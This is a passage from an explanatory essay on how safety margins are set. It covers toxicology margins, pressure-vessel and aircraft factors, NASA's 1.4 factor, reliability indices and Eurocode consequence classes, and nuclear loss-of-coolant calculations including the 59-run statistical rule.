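The disadvantage is that a small margin doesn't oblige anyone to act. A food that exceeds a legal limit is illegal to sell, but officials who are given a margin of 50 for toddlers learn only that they have a problem. EFSA leaves them to decide whether the margin is acceptable, taking into account whether removing the chemical is feasible. This seems a reasonable division of labour, since toxicologists have no special authority on how much cancer risk is worth accepting for fried potatoes. But it also removes the pressure that a default margin puts on a manufacturer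 to pay for a study.

In practice, people tend to treat a margin of 10,000 as a limit. The study of milk in Cyprus describes any margin below 10,000 as an alarming level of risk. But Bennekou and colleagues describe a scale on which smaller margins mean more concern, so a margin of 9,900 should not get the same response as a margin of 50.

Officials have also asked EFSA's panel on animal feed what it meant by "low concern", which it used for additives with margins above 10,000. They wanted to know how likely the additives were to harm the animals, and the panel answered "very unlikely". EFSA guidance attaches approximate probabilities to such phrases, but Bennekou and colleagues point out that the panel was not using "very unlikely" in that sense. The officials still could not tell whether it meant one animal in a thousand or one in a million.

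## How are safety factors set for structures and aircraft?

Engineers can load a copy of a structure until it breaks, but toxicologists can't keep raising a person's dose until it causes harm. As tests, materials and calculations improved, engineers accepted smaller factors. The American code for pressure vessels applied a factor of 5 to the metal's breaking stress until about the 1940s, and then a factor of 4. According to the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board's *Stress Values*, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which writes the code, later lowered it to 3.5. If this factor determines the design, a thin cylinder that needs a 10 mm wall with a factor of 5 needs 8 mm with a factor of 4 and 7 mm with 3.5.

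Better calculation explains part of the fall. ASME (1969) explains that under the older rules, designers calculated only the basic stress around the vessel's wall. They knew that stresses were higher in some places, such as at notches, and relied on the safety factor and some rules of detail to cover them. Jones (1989) writes that in the early 1960s designers gained the finite element method, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. ASME then wrote alternative rules that allowed higher stresses if designers analysed them in detail. Its committee wanted to replace "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge".

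The new rules also set different limits for different kinds of stress. Stress from internal pressure does not fall when the metal starts to stretch, so it can burst the vessel. Stress from uneven heating often disappears once the metal has stretched a little, so ASME sets a higher limit for it.

Indiana's board requires vessels built under a safety factor of 4 to keep it, so their owners cannot use the higher stress values that came with the factor of 3.5. This makes sense if the lower factor depended on newer steel, welding and inspection, which an old vessel may not have had.

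### The aircraft factor of 1.5

For large aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the *limit load* as the greatest load that engineers expect in service. The *ultimate load* is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor, normally 1.5. If the limit load on a wing is 100 tonnes, the wing must carry 100 tonnes without harmful permanent bending and 150 tonnes for at least three seconds without breaking. Manufacturers may show this by calculation alone only for kinds of structure where such calculations have proved reliable.

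The safety factor for aircraft came from how aircraft were already being flown. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) traces its history from 1900, when Wilbur Wright told his father he was building a machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s American engineers generally assumed a factor of 2 between the load that would break an aircraft and the greatest load it would probably meet, but nobody told pilots to stay below half the breaking load. In 1924 James Doolittle put a load of 7.8 times its weight on an aircraft designed for 8.5, which left a factor of only 1.09. The Air Corps raised the design load for fighters to 12 times their weight, and by 1930 a fighter had reached 9 in tests, which left a factor of 1.33.

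The conclusions drawn from those tests also depended on which safety factor engineers assumed. The measured loads on the tail were about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low, while another assumed 1.5 and treated the same measurements as support for that factor.

The Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 for tails in 1930 and for whole aircraft in 1934. A. Epstein, who worked on the Air Corps requirements, later recalled that aircraft were flying at two-thirds of their design load or more without harm. He called the factor an opinion about what was representative of service flying. F. R. Shanley, his counterpart in civil aviation, liked 1.5 partly because it did not penalize existing aircraft. Officials could keep the strength they already required and divide it by 1.5 to find the load pilots were allowed to reach.

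In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen reject some engineers' belief that the safety factor of 1.5 is simply the ratio between the stress that breaks aluminium and the stress that permanently bends it. The ratio was about 1.5 for the new alloy of the 1930s, but between 1.25 and 1.85 for other materials of the time, and the Air Corps had already used a factor of 1.5 for tails. In 1939 the head of the Air Corps structures branch seriously considered lowering the factor because newer alloys had a smaller ratio. He dropped the idea when someone explained that the factor covered uncertainties such as metal fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in part thickness.

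Zipay and colleagues, who are NASA engineers, give a shorter list than Hansson's. They say the factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. In their view it does not cover errors in the analysis, poor design, weak material or missing bolts, whereas Hansson included bad materials and human error. A wing with spare strength may survive any of these problems, even those the factor was not meant to cover. But an engineer who relies on the factor to make up for a badly drilled hole leaves less spare strength for a storm, so the shorter list is the better guide for someone designing or building an aircraft.

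Aircraft sometimes meet loads above the limit. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust far beyond its design limit. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over and fell 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, exceeding the speed limit for its airframe. It landed badly damaged, and all 89 people on board survived.

### Why NASA accepts 1.4

NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) sets a minimum safety factor of 1.4 for metal structures and much higher factors for some other materials.

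| Structure | How NASA checks it | Factor on breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | Loads a separate copy to 1.4 times the limit load | 1.4 |
| Metal | Loads the actual flight structure to 1.2 times the limit load | 1.4 |
| Joints and similar areas in safety-critical composites | Tests | 2.0 |
| Unpressurised glass on robotic missions | Tests | 3.0 |
| Unpressurised glass on robotic missions | Analysis only | 5.0 |

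When NASA tests the actual flight structure, it also requires a factor of 1.25 against permanent bending, so that the test doesn't damage the structure. The factor can be 1.0 if NASA tests a separate copy instead.

The factor of 1.4 came from a study of the booster for the X-20, a planned military spaceplane. Its engineers wanted to save weight and paired the 1.4 with a factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA's programmes kept the 1.4 but often used 1.0 for bending, so the 1.4 stayed in use without one of its original conditions, much as the toxicologists' factor of 100 did.

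Zipay and colleagues estimate that using a safety factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 saves about 4% of an aircraft's structural weight. They also give a simple way to estimate the added risk of failure. Suppose that loads are normally distributed around zero, that the limit load is three standard deviations from zero, and that every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. With a factor of 1.5, the structure breaks at 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance that a load exceeds this is about 1 in 290,000. With 1.4, it breaks at 4.2, and the chance is about 1 in 75,000, roughly four times as high.

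NASA compensated for the lower factor by making high loads less likely. For example, engineers update the flight software on launch day to suit the conditions, and other restrictions limit the loads during re-entry. NASA's standard also allows the lower factor only for structures with well-defined loads, well-understood materials and controlled manufacturing.

On the first space shuttle flight, the pressure wave from the boosters' ignition put an unexpected load on the orbiter by shaking it at one of its natural frequencies. Inspectors later found a buckled strut. Engineers replaced it and used water to damp the wave on later flights.

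A larger safety factor can't by itself replace a test. Some spacecraft engineers came to believe they could skip testing if they designed for a factor of 2. Zipay and colleagues trace this belief to a few special cases, such as parts of the space station that mainly had to withstand loads in orbit, and call the practice unacceptable. If an engineer misunderstands which part carries the load, that part may receive several times the force she calculated, and doubling its strength may not be enough. NASA expects larger factors for most untested metal structures, but it also wants another reason for confidence, such as a simple design or a close resemblance to a structure that passed its tests.

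### The reliability index

Because structures with the same factor can differ greatly in risk, engineers also calculate a *reliability index*, β:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σR² + σS²)

where σR is the standard deviation of the strength and σS that of the load. The top line is the average gap between strength and load, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that gap, provided that strength and load vary independently. The index therefore counts how many standard deviations separate the average structure from failure. If both quantities follow normal distributions, it converts directly into a probability.

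Take a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 100, which is a factor of 1.5. If each has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, these are 15 and 10, and

β = (150 − 100) / √(15² + 10²) = 50 / 18.0 ≈ 2.8

which gives a failure probability of about 0.3%. The table repeats the calculation for other spreads. Its last column divides the cautious strength, which 95% of specimens exceed, by the cautious load, which only 5% of loads exceed.

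| Spread in strength | Spread in load | β | Chance of failure | Ratio of cautious values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.5 | 1 in 70 million | 1.27 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8 | 0.3% | 1.08 |
| 15% | 20% | 1.7 | 5% | 0.85 |

All three structures have a safety factor of 1.5, calculated from mean strength and mean load, but the last is more than three million times as likely to fail as the first. A larger factor doesn't guarantee a smaller risk. A structure with a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100 has a factor of 2, but if strength and load each have a spread of 30%, its chance of failure is about 7%.

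The last column shows that cautious values correct some of this. An engineer who compared them would reject the third structure because its cautious strength is lower than its cautious load. The aircraft rule similarly applies the factor of 1.5 to the greatest expected load instead of the average one. It still doesn't give the same risk in every case, because it doesn't account for how far the load could exceed that expected maximum.

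### Partial factors and their calibration

Until the 1960s, American building codes put the whole safety margin into one factor. Ellingwood's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* gives the example of a rule that kept stress below 60% of the level at which the material yields, a factor of 5/3. Code writers chose the number from experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure it implied. Several disasters then exposed weaknesses in the codes, including a 1971 earthquake near San Fernando and the 1978 collapse of an arena roof in Hartford, Connecticut, under snow and freezing rain.

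A single safety factor works poorly when some loads are much more predictable than others. Engineers know the weight of a roof fairly well, but not the heaviest snow it will have to bear. Suppose they want a reliability index of 3, which is about a 1 in 740 chance of failure, and the roof's strength has a spread of 10%. The mean strength has to be 1.46 times the mean load if the load has a spread of 5%, and 1.81 times if the load has a spread of 20%. A single factor of 1.6 would waste material in the first case and leave the roof too weak in the second.

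*Partial factors* solve this by giving each source of uncertainty its own number. With several loads, the simple rule for one load and one strength becomes

γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + … < φR

where each load Q has its own factor γ, and φ, a number below 1, reduces the code's value for the strength, R. With illustrative factors of 1.2 for the roof's own weight, 1.6 for snow and 0.9 for strength, a roof that weighs 80 and carries 20 of snow needs a strength of 142. A roof that weighs 20 and carries 80 of snow needs 169, although the total load is the same.

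In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood and three other specialists met at the National Bureau of Standards to choose such factors for American buildings, and in 1980 they published the results as *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*. They first collected statistics on loads and materials and worked out how reliable existing designs were (Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues, 1982, *Probability Based Load Criteria*). *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, on the similar method for steel, reports that the reliability index typically fell between 2 and 6, with each extra unit cutting the chance of failure very roughly tenfold.

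The next step was to choose a target, which can be higher for more important buildings, and to find factors that would bring ordinary designs close to it. An engineer can then apply the factors without using the statistics behind them. The load factors entered the national standard in 1982, and Ellingwood reports that they stayed essentially unchanged for almost two decades. Codes for steel, concrete and timber adopted them, so an engineer could use a single set of loads for a building made of several materials.

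The targets came largely from existing practice. If older buildings had been much stronger than they needed to be, the new factors would have preserved most of the excess. Calibration made the risk more even across designs, but it didn't show that the overall level was right. Renwick had similarly fitted his components to a total of 100, but the building engineers had calculated how much safety their old rules provided.

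### Tails that nobody has measured

Ellingwood objects to traditional safety factors mainly because they hide the chance of failure. He accepts that choosing them by judgement works while a technology changes slowly, because engineers can learn from each failure and revise the code. But he argues that rapid changes in design and construction have made this trial and error harder to defend, since the errors may be unacceptable. Stating the probability also lets people outside the profession debate whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse is too high, whereas they have little basis for judging whether a safety factor of 5/3 is too low.

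The usual reply is that the probability of failure depends on the tails of the distributions, where engineers have few measurements or none. For example, suppose the loads on the three structures in the table follow a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for the highest wind or snow load in a year, with the same mean and standard deviation as before. The riskiest structure's chance of failure stays at about 5%, and the middle one's rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%. But the safest structure's chance rises from 1 in 70 million to about 1 in 100,000, which is about 700 times higher.

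The calculation is therefore least reliable for the very safe structures that engineers most want to build. Aerospace engineers have been reluctant to depend on it. NASA considers its fixed factors adequate based on experience, and it approves probabilistic criteria only case by case. Muller and Schmid expected the Air Force to use more reliability calculations but thought some factor would still be necessary because it covers so many contingencies. Whether a very low calculated probability of failure could ever make a factor unnecessary is partly a philosophical question.

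Calibration avoids some of the problem with tails. If engineers use a normal distribution both to calculate the reliability of old buildings and to design new ones, a mistake about the tail affects both results. A new building that matches the target should be about as safe as the old ones, even if the stated probability is wrong by a factor of 100. This works only while new buildings resemble the old ones in their materials, loads and the ways they can fail. For an entirely new kind of structure, engineers have no record of safe designs to match, so they have to take the calculated probability more literally, even though they have the least evidence for it in this case.

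## Should the margin grow with the consequences of failure?

The collapse of an empty barn may hurt nobody, but the collapse of a full concert hall could kill hundreds. Code writers therefore sort structures into *consequence classes* and set stricter targets where failure would have worse consequences. The main example is the Eurocodes, the European design standards for buildings and civil engineering works. BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), the British edition of the basic Eurocode, recommends a minimum reliability index for each of three classes and also offers a multiplier for the loads.

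| Consequences | Examples | Minimum index over 50 years | Chance of failure in 50 years | Load multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Barns, greenhouses | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 9 in a million | 1.1 |

An ordinary factor of 1.5 on snow becomes 1.65 for a concert hall and 1.35 for a barn. The multiplier applies only to loads that make failure more likely. When wind could lift a roof, the roof's own weight helps hold it down, and multiplying that weight by 1.1 would make the roof look safer than it is.

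Countries can choose their own values. Danish Standards' *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2021* (2021) uses 1.1 for the high class in one set of load combinations but 1.0 for the other two classes, so those combinations allow no reduction for a low-class building such as a barn.

A second generation of Eurocodes is now replacing the first, which BSI will withdraw in the UK in March 2028, according to BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026). Formichi, who chairs the subcommittee responsible for the new edition, explains in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* (2025) that it adds one class below the original three and one above. The central target is still 3.8, and national authorities still decide which targets to use. *Second generation Eurocode changes in load combinations*, by the engineering software maker StruSoft, reports that the multipliers for the three original classes are unchanged.

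### Risk categories in the United States

The American standard ASCE 7 has four risk categories. Category I covers buildings whose failure would endanger few people, category II covers most ordinary buildings, and category III covers buildings such as large assembly halls. Category IV is for buildings that a community needs in an emergency, such as hospitals with emergency departments. If an earthquake destroys a hospital, people injured elsewhere lose their treatment too. The City of Tampa's *Risk Category Designations* also lists air traffic control towers and the pumps that maintain water pressure for firefighting in category IV.

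Engineers multiply the design earthquake forces by an *importance factor* that depends on the category. Documentation for ideCAD, a structural design program, gives ASCE 7's target probabilities of collapse in a very rare, severe earthquake.

| Risk category | Seismic importance factor | Chance of collapse in the severe earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | 1.0 | 10% |
| III | 1.25 | 5% |
| IV | 1.5 | 2.5% |

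An ordinary building in most of the United States has an overall chance of about 1% of collapsing in an earthquake over 50 years, more than a hundred times the Eurocode's figure for an office under ordinary loads. The collapse probabilities are "notional values" that express what the code committee intended, and neither experience nor in-depth analysis has validated them. STRUCTURE magazine's *Thoughts on Building Seismic Performance Objectives* reports that the committee first published such figures in the commentary to the 2010 edition, with 6% and 3% for the top two categories.

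The 2022 edition dropped the importance factors for snow and ice. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes*, the edition's maps now give rarer and heavier loads for the higher categories. This should make the extra safety more even from place to place, because a fixed multiplier raises the load by the same proportion everywhere. A very rare snowfall may be only a little heavier than a fairly rare one where winters are much the same, but twice as heavy elsewhere.

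### How a tenth more load can mean a tenth of the risk

The Eurocode's multiplier of 1.1 goes with a cut in failure probability of more than eightfold, whereas the American factor of 1.5 goes with a cut of only fourfold. Most of this difference comes from how uncertain the loads and strengths are. If both are lognormal, the reliability index is

β = ln(median strength / median load) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio of strength to load. Raising the load factor by 10% makes the engineer provide 10% more strength, which adds ln(1.1), or 0.095, to the top line. The index therefore rises by 0.095 / s. The table starts from an index of 3.8, or 72 failures in a million.

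| s | Rise in the index | New chance of failure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 in a million | about 70-fold |
| 0.19 | 0.50 | 9 in a million | about 8-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 27 in a million | under 3-fold |

An s of 0.19 corresponds to a spread of about 10% in strength and 16% in load, and gives the Eurocode's step of 0.5 between classes. The response of buildings to earthquakes is much less certain. If s is 0.6 and an ordinary building has a 10% chance of collapse, a building 1.25 times as strong has a 4.9% chance and one 1.5 times as strong has a 2.5% chance, which are almost exactly the ASCE 7 figures.

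The result also depends on the tails of the load distribution. Suppose an engineer knows a structure's strength exactly, and the load has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. She designs for a failure probability of 7 in 100,000, then adds 10% to the strength. The extra strength cuts the probability of failure by a factor of about 50 if the load follows a normal distribution, but by a factor of less than 5 if it follows a Gumbel distribution. For the Eurocode's targets, code writers usually assumed normal distributions for variable loads "for simplicity", although BSI concedes that extreme-value distributions, such as the Gumbel, would be more appropriate.

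Some hazards may have even heavier tails. If a load twice as large is only eight times rarer, 10% more strength prevents only a quarter of failures, and cutting failures tenfold requires more than doubling the strength.

### Checking the design and the site

Extra strength may not help if the designer forgot a load or the builder left out the reinforcement. BSI warns that the actual rate of failure depends significantly on human error, which partial factors don't cover. The first-generation Eurocode therefore suggests more independent checking for the higher classes.

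| Consequences | Who checks the design | Who inspects the construction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The designer | The people doing the work |
| Medium | Other people in the organisation | The organisation, under its own procedures |
| High | A different organisation | A third party |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary bad luck destroys 7 in 100,000 offices and gross errors destroy another 10. The multiplier of 1.1 cuts the first number to about 1, so the total falls from 17 to 11. If an outside checker instead catches three-quarters of the gross errors, the total falls to about 10 with no extra steel.

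For the high class, the standard normally recommends measures like these over the load multiplier. Checking can also be stricter than the class requires. For example, a lighting pole may be put in the low class to save money but still get closer supervision, presumably because a manufacturer may make thousands of poles from one design.

Better inspection can also justify a smaller factor on the material. BSI describes this as compensation, which leaves reliability unchanged. An engineer who has used stricter inspection to justify using less steel shouldn't also count that inspection as extra protection for a concert hall.

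The second generation of Eurocodes states that it makes no allowance for gross human errors. This matches the NASA engineers' narrow view of what a factor covers, not Hansson's broader list. A new annex deals with design quality, checking, workmanship and inspection, but each country's law determines how far it applies. Calgaro chaired the Eurocode committee when he wrote *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes*, which calls the organisation of the construction industry a serious source of risk. It mentions cost-cutting and increased subcontracting, neither of which a load multiplier addresses.

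### Where the steps came from

Building codes had no formal reliability targets before 1970, according to Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*. He gives a simple economic argument for linking the target to the cost of failure. Let X be the amount of strength, C₁ the cost of each unit of it, and C_f the cost of a failure. If the yearly chance of failure P falls exponentially as strength increases, the total cost over n years is

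C = C₀ + C₁X + nC_f P, with P = exp(−X / a)

where C₀ is the cost that doesn't depend on strength, and a measures how slowly the chance of failure falls. The total is lowest when

P = aC₁ / (nC_f)

If failure would cost ten times as much, the optimal probability of failure is a tenth as high. Reaching it takes an extra 2.3a of strength, whether the cost rises from 1 million to 10 million or from 10 million to 100 million. This supports adding a similar margin at each higher class, provided that the cost of failure rises by a similar multiple from one class to the next.

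It doesn't support the Eurocode's particular numbers. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, derived its own tentative targets from cost–benefit analysis. Its *Target Reliability* defines classes by the ratio of total cost (construction plus direct failure costs) to construction cost. The ratio is below about 2 for farm buildings, between 2 and 5 for offices, and between 5 and 10 for hospitals and theatres. JCSS also sets a higher target where extra safety is cheap.

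| Consequences | Eurocode, chance of failure per year | JCSS, normal cost of safety | JCSS, low cost of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Medium | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| High | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in a million |

When safety measures have a normal cost, the JCSS target for the chance of failure is half as high for a hospital as for an office, whereas the Eurocode's target falls about thirteenfold from its medium class to its high class. The comparison is rough, because the classes don't match exactly and the JCSS targets apply to whole structures or their dominant way of failing, while the Eurocode's apply to individual members. Justifying the Eurocode's larger reduction by cost alone would require a much larger difference in failure costs than the JCSS ratios allow.

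Deaths could justify a larger step if the limit is on expected deaths. If a hall's collapse would kill 1,000 people and an office's would kill 50, the hall needs a chance of failure 20 times lower to have the same expected deaths, but the Eurocode's 50-year targets differ by a factor of only about 8. A limit on each person's risk gives no reason for a larger step, since a spectator among a thousand is entitled to the same protection as an office worker.

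Economists can include deaths in the optimisation through the Life Quality Index, which weighs spending on safety against how much it lengthens life. However, *Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* warns that this may allow more risk to life than current designs do. For members whose failure could kill many people, it recommends inferring the target reliability from accepted practice instead.

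BSI reports that most of the Eurocode's partial factors come mainly from calibration to a long building tradition. The Eurocode's one-year reliability targets of 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2 match those a 1978 Nordic report proposed for brittle failures, which give no warning. The Nordic report set lower targets for failures in which a structure bends visibly first, but the Eurocode's three classes don't make this distinction.

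Code writers had a chance to rely more on optimisation in the second generation. Formichi quotes a background study in which optimisation raised the factor on snow from 1.5 to 2.35 and on wind to 1.94, and lowered the factor on permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.20. The study advised caution because the theory was open to question, existing buildings had no record of unsatisfactory performance, and the change could be very expensive. The existing factors remained as an "acceptable compromise".

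The classes also differ less clearly in practice than on paper. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* calculated reliability for many design situations. Average reliability was generally above the target, but results varied widely and a non-negligible share fell short. Two offices could therefore differ in reliability by more than the half-point step between an office and a concert hall.

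### Failures worse than the top class

The economic formula puts no upper limit on the margin. If a failure would cost 1,000 times as much as an office collapse, the optimal probability of failure is 1,000 times lower, or 7 in 100 million over 50 years. With s at 0.19, the lognormal calculation requires only 32% more strength, which seems implausibly little for protection against a catastrophe. With the heavy tail described earlier, the same reduction requires ten times the strength. And if gross errors destroy 1 structure in 10,000, no multiplier on the expected loads will bring the total probability of failure near 7 in 100 million.

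Code writers have not extended the steps this far. Under the first-generation Eurocode, members above the top class are considered individually, and *Eurocode*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that dams and nuclear installations may need other provisions. The second generation gives the most serious failures their own class, but StruSoft reports that the standard doesn't fully cover that class, which leaves engineers to find and justify additional measures.

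JCSS recommends a full cost–benefit analysis when total costs exceed ten times the construction cost and the failure cost is also large in absolute terms. It adds that the conclusion might be not to build the structure.

JCSS recommends a lower reliability target when loads or strengths have a spread above 40%, because high reliability would be prohibitively expensive. The formula also implies a lower target, since a larger *a* raises the optimal chance of failure. This may be sensible for a warehouse in an earthquake zone. But for a structure whose collapse could destroy a town, it means accepting more risk because engineers understand the structure less well, and deciding not to build may be easier to defend.

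Sometimes engineers can reduce the consequences of failure instead of increasing the margin. In 1968 a gas explosion in one flat at Ronan Point, a London tower block, brought down a corner of the building. The second-generation Eurocode requires *robustness*, meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause damage out of proportion to its size. If the floors can stay up after a wall is destroyed, an explosion wrecks one flat instead of a column of them, even if nobody had estimated its probability.

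## Should a safety analysis assume the worst or state its uncertainty?

Engineers have to calculate, with help from smaller experiments, whether a power reactor's fuel would survive a break in its largest pipe. They can't break the pipe in a working reactor to find out, the way they can load a wing until it breaks. American regulators have argued most about the calculation for the *loss-of-coolant accident*, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses water faster than its normal supply can replace it.

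The fuel consists of uranium pellets inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called *cladding*. Water under high pressure flows past the tubes and carries away their heat. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure drops and much of the water escapes as steam within about half a minute. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay still produces heat, at first about 6% of full power. Emergency pumps and tanks then refill the reactor vessel, covering the fuel from the bottom up. The cladding gets hotter until the water reaches it.

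The zirconium tubes that hold reactor fuel, called cladding, react with steam when they get hot. The reaction gives off more heat, produces hydrogen and makes the metal brittle, so the tubes may shatter when water suddenly cools them. The pieces could then block the flow of water through the core. Section 50.46 of the US nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*) therefore requires the calculated cladding temperature to stay at or below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). It limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness and sets a similar limit on hydrogen. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the temperature and oxidation limits are mainly a practical substitute for calculating that shape directly.

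### Prescribed pessimism

When these limits took effect in 1974, operators had only one approved way to show that they met them. They had to follow eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, which has about 40 required and acceptable features, by the NRC's count. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors.) Many of the features are deliberately pessimistic. For example, the analyst has to assume that:

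- the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power
- radioactive decay produces 20% more heat than a draft standard of 1971 predicted
- the zirconium never runs short of steam to react with
- the most damaging single equipment failure has disabled part of the emergency cooling
- for some breaks, the first emergency water to arrive escapes without cooling the fuel

The NRC later explained in the Federal Register (1988) that this pessimism had served the public well in 1974, when it was very uncertain how the emergency cooling would perform. A prescribed calculation is also easier to review. An inspector can check that an operator multiplied the decay heat by 1.2, but checking a claim about the most likely temperature is much harder.

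The size of each allowance wasn't always well justified. *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, from the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, quotes the Commission as saying that the 1974 record doesn't appear to document why the allowance on power was 2%.

Multiplying cautious inputs also compounds their caution. By 1988, research had led the NRC to conclude that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K. It worried that unrealistic calculations could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures. A large break usually determines whether a plant meets the limits, but small breaks are more likely. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which the reactor lost water through a stuck-open valve, the NRC's action plan called for more realistic calculations of small breaks.

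### When the worst assumption isn't obvious

To assume the worst, an analyst has to know which direction is worse. A smaller flow out of the break sometimes gives a higher temperature than the largest flow. Appendix K therefore requires analysts to try at least three values of a coefficient that scales the break, from 0.6 to 1.0, and to go lower if the temperature is still rising at 0.6. At Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona, the break that came closest to the oxidation limit had a coefficient of 0.8. Analysts must also check whether the cladding gets hotter if the main pumps seize or if they spin freely.

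No single set of assumptions about pressure in the containment, the strong building around the reactor, is the worst for both the building and the fuel. Engineers checking whether the building could burst would assume a high pressure and perhaps a failure of the sprays that reduce it. But low pressure is worse for the fuel, because steam then takes up more room and is harder to push out of the reactor, so water rises more slowly around the fuel. For the cladding calculation, Appendix K therefore requires a cautiously low pressure, with every pressure-reducing system working.

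At least one approved part of the calculation erred on the unsafe side. Appendix K allowed analysts to use the Dougall–Rohsenow correlation, a formula for how quickly heat passes from the cladding to the surrounding steam and water. Later research showed that it overestimated this cooling under some conditions, which makes the calculated temperature too low. In 1988 the NRC removed the formula from its list of acceptable methods but let existing users keep it, because comparisons with more realistic computer codes showed that these users' calculations were still very cautious overall.

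This kind of compensation has the same weakness as using one generous uncertainty factor to make up for another that is too small. If an operator later corrected an unrelated pessimistic assumption, the error in the cooling formula would matter more. The NRC addressed this by making permission to use the formula lapse once changes to a model had lowered its calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more.

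Operators must also report significant errors in their models within 30 days. The NRC adds up the sizes of the errors regardless of direction, so an error that raises the calculated temperature by 40 °F and one that lowers it by 40 °F count as 80 °F, which is above the 50 °F threshold. Some commenters wanted to report only errors that had made the result too low. The NRC refused because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model.

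### Best estimate plus uncertainty

Since 1988, operators have been able to choose a second method, called *best estimate plus uncertainty*. They calculate the accident as realistically as they can, estimate how wrong the result might be, and show with a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC accepts the 95th percentile for this purpose. Germany has a similar criterion of at least a 95% probability of staying below 1,200 °C (Kloos and Pointner, 2016, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*).

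To start the analysis, specialists list everything that could affect the temperature and rank the items by importance. Heat stored in the fuel and the speed at which water rises through the core might rank high, while heat loss through a distant pipe might not matter. Ranking keeps the work manageable, but if the specialists leave out something important, the later steps are unlikely to reveal it.

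The analysts next compare their computer code with experiments and give each important quantity a probability distribution. Where Appendix K requires 1.2 times the standard decay heat, they might use a distribution centred on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.03. They draw one value at random from every distribution, run the code, and record the peak cladding temperature. They repeat this with new draws to build a distribution of temperatures, then compare a high percentile of it with 2,200 °F.

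One commenter told the NRC that the change was illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that safety factors are needed because of uncertainty and should shrink as the uncertainty does, and that money spent on excess margin could do more for safety elsewhere. The NRC also required the new estimates to include their uncertainty, which EPA did not require for methylene chloride.

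The NRC also thought that the choice of method made little difference to public risk, because large breaks are rare. The 95% applies only if the pipe breaks. If that happened, hypothetically, once in 100,000 years of operation, a 5% chance of exceeding the temperature limit would mean exceeding it once in 2 million years.

### Why 59 runs are enough

Each run of the code can take a long time, so analysts want to do as few as possible. A common rule is to do 59 runs and report the highest temperature.

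By definition, a random run has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile. The chance that *n* independent runs all fall below it is 0.95ⁿ. The highest result is too low only if this happens, so the chance that it is at least as high as the 95th percentile is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that the highest result is at least as high as the 95th percentile is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.15% for 59. So 59 is the smallest number of runs whose highest result bounds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 90 runs.

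The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the shape of the temperature distribution or the number of uncertain inputs. By contrast, testing every combination of a high and a low value for 20 inputs would take more than a million runs. The rule can also cover several limits at once. If an analyst counts a run as a pass only when it meets the limits on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, 59 passes out of 59 show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would pass.

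With so few runs, the highest one usually overshoots the true 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the rule on distributions with known percentiles. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but their estimate from the highest of 59 runs was 2.313. If the mean temperature is 1,600 °F and the standard deviation is 150 °F, the true 95th percentile is about 1,847 °F and the reported value would typically be about 1,947 °F. An operator can reduce this excess by doing more runs. The second-highest of 93 runs gives the same 95% confidence and would be about 30 °F lower on average.

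The operator has to decide on the number of runs in advance. If it did two sets of 59 and reported the lower of the two maximums, its confidence would fall from 95% to about 91%. A reviewer couldn't detect this from the reported number alone and would need a record of all the runs.

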